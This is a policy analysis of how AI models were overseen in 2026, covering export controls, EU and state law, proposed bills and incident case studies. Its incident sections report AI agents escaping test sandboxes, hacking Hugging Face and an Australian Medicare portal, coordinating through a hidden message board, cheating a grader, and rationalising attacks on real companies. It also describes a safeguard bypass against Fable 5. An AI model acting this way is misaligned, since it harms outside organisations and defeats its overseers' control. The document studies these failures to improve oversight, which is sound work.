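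The department acted after reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do forbidden hacking tasks. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An unnamed White House official said the department used export controls as a last resort, after "begging them for hours to work with us". Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) describes both sides and says Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

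The department lifted the controls on June 30, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other developers couldn't use them to learn what the government would accept.

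The legal basis for the order is uncertain. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited its power over emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that using software over the internet isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that power already. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

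Executive Order 14409 set up an assessment that officials couldn't enforce. The export controls let them enforce a decision with no required assessment or public standard, so Anthropic could dispute whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous but had no published threshold to cite.

### Could early review become a weapon?

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of partners. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events turned a voluntary programme into a licensing system in practice. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

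If these critics are right, the problem with the executive order is that officials have power without rules, rather than too little power. They could delay a company they dislike and approve its competitor. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and the two were still in court over it. The Center for American Progress also imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. Before Trump signed the order, the James Madison Institute warned that a government able to hold up a developer's revenue could demand concessions, including limits on a model's output.

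These are mostly warnings about what could happen. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. OpenAI also received a request rather than a public order, so nobody outside knows what would have happened if it had refused. But when the criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell an honest security decision from a political one.

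Early access also has commercial value. A security company that receives a powerful model a month before its rivals can find and repair more flaws, and perhaps win its rivals' customers. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports critics' fears that the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes. First, the Defense Department would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Currently, the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider checks for mistakes. Second, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would publish the qualifications a trusted partner needs.

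The research centres already have secure facilities and staff who do related work, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. But they do depend on the government, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure. Published criteria would help more with favouritism, because a rejected company could show that it qualified. Neither change would let officials stop a dangerous model, since the final decision would still cover only its designation and who gets early access.

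The Atlantic Council's proposals deal more directly with stopping a model. The government would publish its criteria, and the Commerce Department could restrict a model only after its testing centre made a written finding. An emergency order would require officials to find broad, ongoing harm and send their evidence to Congress within 48 hours. It would expire after 30 days unless they produced new evidence. The government could still have shut down Fable 5 for 19 days under these rules, but Anthropic could have appealed against a written case.

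A requirement to show ongoing harm might be too strict. If a test shows that a model can disable power stations, officials should be able to act before anyone uses it to do so. A rule that required only imminent harm would allow this, but would also give officials more opportunity to exaggerate a test result.

### The European Union's powers

European law gives officials a more regular path from a finding to an order. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, it can take these steps:

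1. It can require a developer to hand over documents and other information.
2. If those aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. It can ask the developer to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

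A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a model, so customers may already be using the model while the Commission notices a problem, gathers evidence and completes its procedure. This is much better for developers than a licensing system, but it gives little protection against harm in the first few days after release. A recall also can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, and removing a model from the European market doesn't stop its developer from using it internally in California.

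Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model before release, with two main exceptions. They can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early for evaluators and can't find any. In the second case they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

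The second exception is understandable because evaluators are scarce, but a developer that sets demanding conditions or a short deadline will find fewer willing ones. The AI Office therefore needs to examine how the developer searched as well as whether it found anyone.

### State laws

American states have more power to punish a developer's failures than to stop a model. In California, the attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to publish or follow its safety framework, or to report serious incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million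 for later ones.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 to make the largest models more transparent and accountable. The bill's outside audits should make it harder for a developer to publish a good framework and then ignore it, but they don't give anyone the power to halt a release.

These penalties are small for the companies involved. Suppose a developer has yearly revenue of $20 billion. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, or 3%. If breaking a rule let the developer release a model one month earlier and earn an extra $100 million, a $1 million penalty would take away only 1% of the gain. A penalty of that size is a weak deterrent by itself, although a state could pursue several violations at once,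 and bad publicity might cost the developer more than the penalty.

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. A president can tell the Justice Department to challenge a state law in court but can't repeal it, so developers still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

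### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would explicitly empower the federal government to stop a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. The largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed private verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the developer was adequately controlling catastrophic risks.

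According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a verifier that thought a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then issue an emergency order, which the developer could challenge in court. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says an order could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, so it could apply to models that had not been released.

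Under this design, a private verifier would make the assessment, but only the secretary could issue an order based on it. The verifier therefore couldn't shut down a competitor's product or trade its approval for future work. But the developer would still choose the verifier, which creates problems of dependence. The emergency power also applies only to catastrophic risks that are present or impending. A model that sometimes broke into small companies' servers might do a lot of damage without meeting that standard.

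The secretary would also need a practical way to carry out the order. Anthropic had to shut out all its users because it couldn't quickly identify the foreign ones. A separate proposal, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to stay technically able to shut down their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

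Neither proposal was law in early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act hadn't passed the House, and Congress will have to start again with a new bill after the current session ends in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan was rewriting the act and might proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would leave stricter state laws in place and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump could veto a bill.

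### The White House accord

The one-page White House accord of September 29, 2026 leaves enforcement to the companies that agreed to it: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI business. Under the accord, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it, each company monitors its models for dangerous skills and unintended access to computer systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems, and an outside auditor and a board committee add further checks.

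On December 3, officials and the companies set deadlines for some of these steps. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by December 31. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls, and each "will aim to" complete its board committee's review of compliance.

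The deadlines make the accord easier to check, since a company will either have hired an auditor by the end of the year or not. But if the auditor finds that the controls fail, the board can order a fix or delay a model, and nobody outside can make it do so. The board might act much faster than a regulator could if it takes the finding seriously, but it can also overrule the auditor without a penalty under the accord if it thinks a delay would cost too much.

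### What public testers can do

America's main civilian testing body has little money and no power to restrict models. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, AISI, gets.

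A budget of $10 million can pay for useful tests, but it is small for this field. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year in salary and overheads, it would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computing. Anthropic expects to spend at least 20 times CAISSI's budget each year on its evaluation project with Accenture.

The centre has also lacked stable leadership. The government hired and dismissed a director within days in April, and the next director resigned after a few months. In June the administration told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Associated Press reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politics affect the results, while others hope it will bring the centre more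 attention and money.

CAISI's strongest asset is probably its agreements with developers, which by May covered Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. It can test models that ordinary researchers can't see, and it has used this experience to help write guidance on incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten practices, including shutting down unwanted behaviour and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. But both the agreements and the practices are voluntary.

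AISI has far more money and technical skill, but it can't demand access to a model or delay its release. It can still influence developers by finding a problem before release, and ministers can use its results when they write laws. If a developer rejects its advice, AISI can only publish its findings or appeal to the government. The EU's AI Office has strong legal powers but probably too few specialists.

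### Does a regulator need its own testers?

A regulator with no testers has to trust someone else's account of what a model can do. In the Fable 5 dispute, for example, a government team could have run the Amazon researchers' tasks on several models and compared the results. This would have tested Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same things, though it wouldn't have settled whether to restrict Fable 5.

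A public regulator with a legal right of access can also keep testing when a developer objects, whereas a nonprofit can lose its access if the developer declines to renew its contract. Public testers can use classified information about real attackers, which matters when judging whether a model would help a particular hostile state.

One reason for governments to rely on others for testing is that specialists are scarce. If every government built a full testing team, they would compete with one another, with nonprofits and with AI developers for the same people, and they can't easily match the developers' salaries. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* suggests a federally funded research centre for the Commerce Department, partly because it could recruit more competitively than an ordinary government office.

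Government testers have their own incentives. An administration may be reluctant to accept a bad result about an American model because it wants American companies to win, or too eager to accept one because it is fighting with the company. Private assessors who publish separately can expose this bias. CAISI's silence since June is a reason not to rely on one government body for all the evidence.

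Two California bills from 2025 show how a state could use private assessors while overseeing them. As introduced, SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would give a developer a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report auditors' misconduct, which would make auditors easier to identify and discipline. Certification has greater legal consequences than registration, because a mistaken approval could make it harder for an injured person to win compensation.

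Established regulators usually share the work of testing with the companies they oversee. Drug companies run their own clinical trials under FDA rules, and carmakers test their own fuel economy while the EPA repeats some of the tests. These arrangements work because the regulator can specify the test, understand the result and run or order another one. Without those abilities, the regulator would struggle to know which results to doubt.

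AI regulators could follow the same approach. Developers and private assessors would do most of the testing, while a smaller public team would choose some tests to repeat and investigate any conflicting results. AI tests are harder to repeat than fuel economy tests, so the public team would need considerable skill, but it wouldn't need to assess every model from scratch.

A regulator would also need to have experts in place before an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could wait up to 72 hours before referring a model, and the secretary would then have to decide whether to stop it. A regulator that began looking for experts at that point would probably have to accept either the verifier's judgement or the developer's.

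## Which part of oversight failed in the cases of 2026?

In 2026 AI developers held back or restricted several models after testing them. That year agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into the computers of outside organisations, mostly while the companies were testing how well the agents could hack. Four questions help to compare these cases:

- Assessment: did anyone know what the model could do before the decision or the harm?
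- Access: could outsiders examine the model and the company's records?
- Incentives: did the company have good reason to disclose what it found?
- Authority: could anyone outside the company have changed or stopped what it was doing?

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's decision in April to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a capability test changing a release. Outside contractors had checked some of the model's findings, but nobody outside the company had clear authority to require the restriction. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, still didn't give officials that authority.

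Anthropic's incentives were mixed. It gave up sales, but announcing that a model is too good at hacking for general release is also good publicity. A company that found something merely embarrassing, such as a model that often deceived its users, would have less reason to announce it.

In June Anthropic responded less drastically to the same kind of result. On June 9 it released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used, and its safety depended heavily on them.

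Three days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which lasted 18 days. The assessment at issue concerned the model's safeguards, not its capability. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass those safeguards, and with it Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic replied that other models could do the same, based on its own tests. It says that many weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the bypass as reported gave attackers nothing new. But the tests covered only the tasks in Amazon's report, so they don't show what a determined attacker could have obtained with the same technique. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result.

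Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It says government testers at CAISI tried the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The administration had told CAISI that month to pause its public reports, so the public has to rely on Anthropic's account. If CAISI did find the original safeguards that strong, the case for emergency controls was weak.

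Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass. It proposed scoring each one on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion requires a capability assessment, because the same bypass matters much more in a strong model than in a weak one.

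### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran them in isolated virtual computers. The agents got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face while looking for material to help them with the test. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

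OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report describe who learned what, and when:

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left messages for one another and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alarm | On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that it didn't need to stop |
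| July 5 | A second alarm followed the failure of an internal service | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, and took it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarted the hacking tests | |
| July 10–13 | Agents found Hugging Face login details and broke into its systems | OpenAI didn't notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced an attack by an AI agent | The public knew of the attack, but not whose agent it was |
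| July 19–20 | A third alarm led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack | OpenAI told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced its involvement | The public |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. By July 5, OpenAI had stronger evidence of its models' abilities than a benchmark could have provided, because agents had taken over a real system inside the company. Staff repaired the system and resumed testing two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the problem didn't know about the agents' message board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

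The test scores wouldn't have revealed the break-in at Hugging Face either. OpenAI found that many agents had already obtained the expected answers by cheating, but kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the grading program also checked how they had reached the answer. Breaking in therefore couldn't improve their scores.

The test also measured agents that were supposed to be working separately. Once they could share discoveries and divide up the work, they probably achieved far more than one agent could have. A test of single agents therefore gives only a lower bound on what a group can do.

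OpenAI also had unexamined evidence about the agents' propensities. After the attack, it reviewed its records and found that agents had probed off-limits systems more and more often during a training run that contributed to the research model. The test made matters worse, because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. Those tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

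No outside assessor was examining these tests when the attack happened. METR and Redwood Research investigated afterwards, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from July 7 to July 13. All the warnings up to July 5 fell outside that period, so the public knows about them mainly from OpenAI, which deserves some credit for publishing them.

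OpenAI had much less choice about whether to disclose the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI went public the day after it connected the attack to its models.

Nobody outside OpenAI knew about the test, so only people inside could have stopped it on June 27 or kept it switched off after July 5. More authority wouldn't have helped them unless they had also recognised the danger.

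### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. On July 23 it began reviewing 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had found six runs in which models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on July 30, three days after the company notified the victims. The two organisations Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

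In each test, Anthropic had asked a model to break into a fictional target and told the model it had no internet access. The test environments came from Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The models did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on. In another case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. It had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it convinced itself that the internet it was using was fake, partly because the calendar showed 2026. A third model, which was internal, compromised a company's application but stopped when it realised that the target was real.

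Better knowledge of the models' capabilities would have made little difference. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, far below what Anthropic had reported about Mythos Preview in April. Oversight lacked a check that the tests were really sealed off and someone to read the records while the tests were running.

Outside involvement didn't prevent the problem. Irregular helped create the test environments, but both it and Anthropic overlooked the open connection for months. One break-in happened in January, two months before METR's embedded assessment at Anthropic, but the company didn't discover it until August. Even an assessor with excellent access can miss a problem in a part of the company that nobody asked them to examine.

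The break-ins were also rare. The first review found them in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 10,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 36% chance of finding any of the six, so occasional spot checks would probably have missed them.

Anthropic's first review also missed the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says the company had overlooked a set of test runs. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic found these runs while compiling material for METR, which was going to investigate the break-ins. Outside access helped here before METR had read anything, because Anthropic had to gather its records.

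Anthropic also changed its explanation of what went wrong. In July it described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, blamed poor operational security but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions. The first explanation made the models look better, and it came only a week after the review began. METR's investigation should be a useful check, because its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and lets employees share confidential information.

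### The Medicare portal

In June, one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending on the internet. OpenAI wasn't running a hacking test, and the agent didn't have the usual safeguards of the company's public models. A statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, denied the agent access to some information, and the agent found a way around the block.

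The damage was small. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI says that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had seen patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The case is more useful for showing how slowly the information travelled.

Emails and text messages released by the Australian government show where the time went. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

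| Stage | Dates, Australian time | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI's security team had documented it | June 19 to August 12 | up to 54 days |
| Until OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare | August 12 to September 10 | at least 29 days |
| Until the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials knew | September 10 to 19 | 9 days |

The first delay was a failure of monitoring. OpenAI found the break-in only because the Hugging Face attack led it to review billions of earlier runs. During the second delay, OpenAI already knew about the break-in. It may have needed time to check the finding and work out who else its agents had affected, but a brief early warning would have let Australia start its own checks. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long".

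OpenAI sent its message to an inbox where the public reports security flaws, and the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 but didn't tell the prime minister's office until September 19. The government was therefore responsible for only about a tenth of the 92-day delay.

A legal deadline might have shortened the wait. California's 15-day limit, for example, would have required a report by August 27. But the harm was probably too small for California's law to cover, and the report would have gone to California officials. When Australia learned of the break-in, it could investigate and fix its own system, but it had no dedicated AI safety law to use against OpenAI. The government hopes to introduce one in 2027.

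### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next major release came soon after these discoveries. In August the company said it was strengthening its safeguards because of the Hugging Face attack and, separately, because of what its forthcoming Astra model could do. On September 1 it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its own safety framework. It began releasing the model two days later but gave only a small group of users access to the most powerful hacking abilities.

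The capability assessment changed how OpenAI released Astra but didn't stop the release. OpenAI defined the threshold, judged that Astra had reached it, and decided what safeguards were enough. Announcing the result brought OpenAI closer scrutiny and some of the same publicity that Anthropic got from its announcement about Mythos Preview.

Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, which is a finding about propensity. OpenAI had just released a model with Critical hacking ability, so ability alone evidently wasn't a reason to withhold the next one.

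This is a sensible response to what happened in the summer. OpenAI ran the July test because it already thought its models might be dangerous hackers, but it hadn't expected them to attack a company that had nothing to do with their task. Outsiders, however, know about the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra mainly through the press, and can't judge how badly the model failed or how strict the tests were.

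### How the cases compare

| Case | Was the capability known? | Did outsiders have access beforehand? | Was there good reason to disclose? | Could outsiders act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Yes | Contractors checked some findings | Mixed: lost sales, but good publicity | No clear power |
| Fable 5 (June) | Yes, but its safeguards were in dispute | Yes, including Amazon's researchers | Anthropic had little choice | Yes, the Commerce Department |
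| Medicare portal (June) | Suspected | None known | Weak | Only after OpenAI reported it |
| Hugging Face (July) | Strongly suspected | None known | Strong once the victim had gone public | Not in time |
| Anthropic's tests (from January) | Yes | Irregular supplied the environments | Mixed: most victims hadn't noticed, but OpenAI had just disclosed a worse case | Not in time |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Yes | Some outside testing | Mixed | The European Commission, after release |
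| GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Probably | Unclear | Weak | Not before release |

Both companies knew or strongly suspected that their models could hack, so ignorance of capabilities doesn't explain any of the break-ins. They knew much less about what the models were doing at the time and whether the barriers around them worked.

A lack of outside authority doesn't explain the pattern either, because that authority was also missing in April, when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview by choice. Authority still matters, and it matters most when a developer wants to go ahead with something dangerous. Fable 5 is the only case here in which a government overrode a developer's decision to release a model, and whether the model was dangerous enough to justify that is still disputed.

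The clearest difference is when the problems arose. Before a release, somebody needs the test results to decide whether to go ahead. The break-ins happened during tests and internal work, when nobody had to make such a decision. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked what happened.

Many of the rules meant to give outsiders a role, including the American executive order and the European code, also focus on release. Neither would necessarily have helped anyone notice agents misbehaving in an internal test. The proposed FRONTIER Act comes closer because its emergency orders could cover internal use, but the commerce secretary would still need to hear about the danger in time.

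The break-ins also called for different remedies. At OpenAI in June and July, staff needed to recognise that a security problem was also evidence about the models. Anthropic needed to check its test environments and read its records sooner. In the Medicare case, once OpenAI had found the break-in, it mainly needed a reason to report it quickly.

### How the incidents came to light

These are only a few cases, and the break-ins are even weaker evidence than their number suggests because they weren't discovered independently. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led to Anthropic's review. OpenAI then found the Medicare break-in during its own review, and Anthropic found the January break-in while preparing for METR. If nobody had noticed the July attack, the other incidents might still be unknown.

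The number of known incidents therefore depends on how hard each company looked and what it chose to announce. A developer that never searched its records could appear to have had no incidents. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites, and that OpenAI didn't disclose this until Reuters had made it public.

Successful assessments can be just as hard to see. If a test reveals a problem early and the developer quietly retrains the model, there may be nothing to report. So although the public cases can show that a test sometimes changes a decision, we can't use them to estimate how often tests prevent harm.

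Most of the details also come from the companies themselves, and a review on a different subject suggests how much difference an outside reader can make. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the assessors agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But after seeing private data, they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold meant to give early warning of AI systems speeding up AI research. Anthropic had studied this capability closely, but the assessors still weren't sure it had placed the models on the right side of the threshold.

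The incidents would be easier to interpret if developers also reported searches that found nothing. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Anthropic has encouraged other developers to search their records as it did. Outsiders can currently compare only how often companies disclose breakouts. If developers all looked for the same kinds of behaviour and published how many runs they had searched, outsiders could start to compare how often agents break out.
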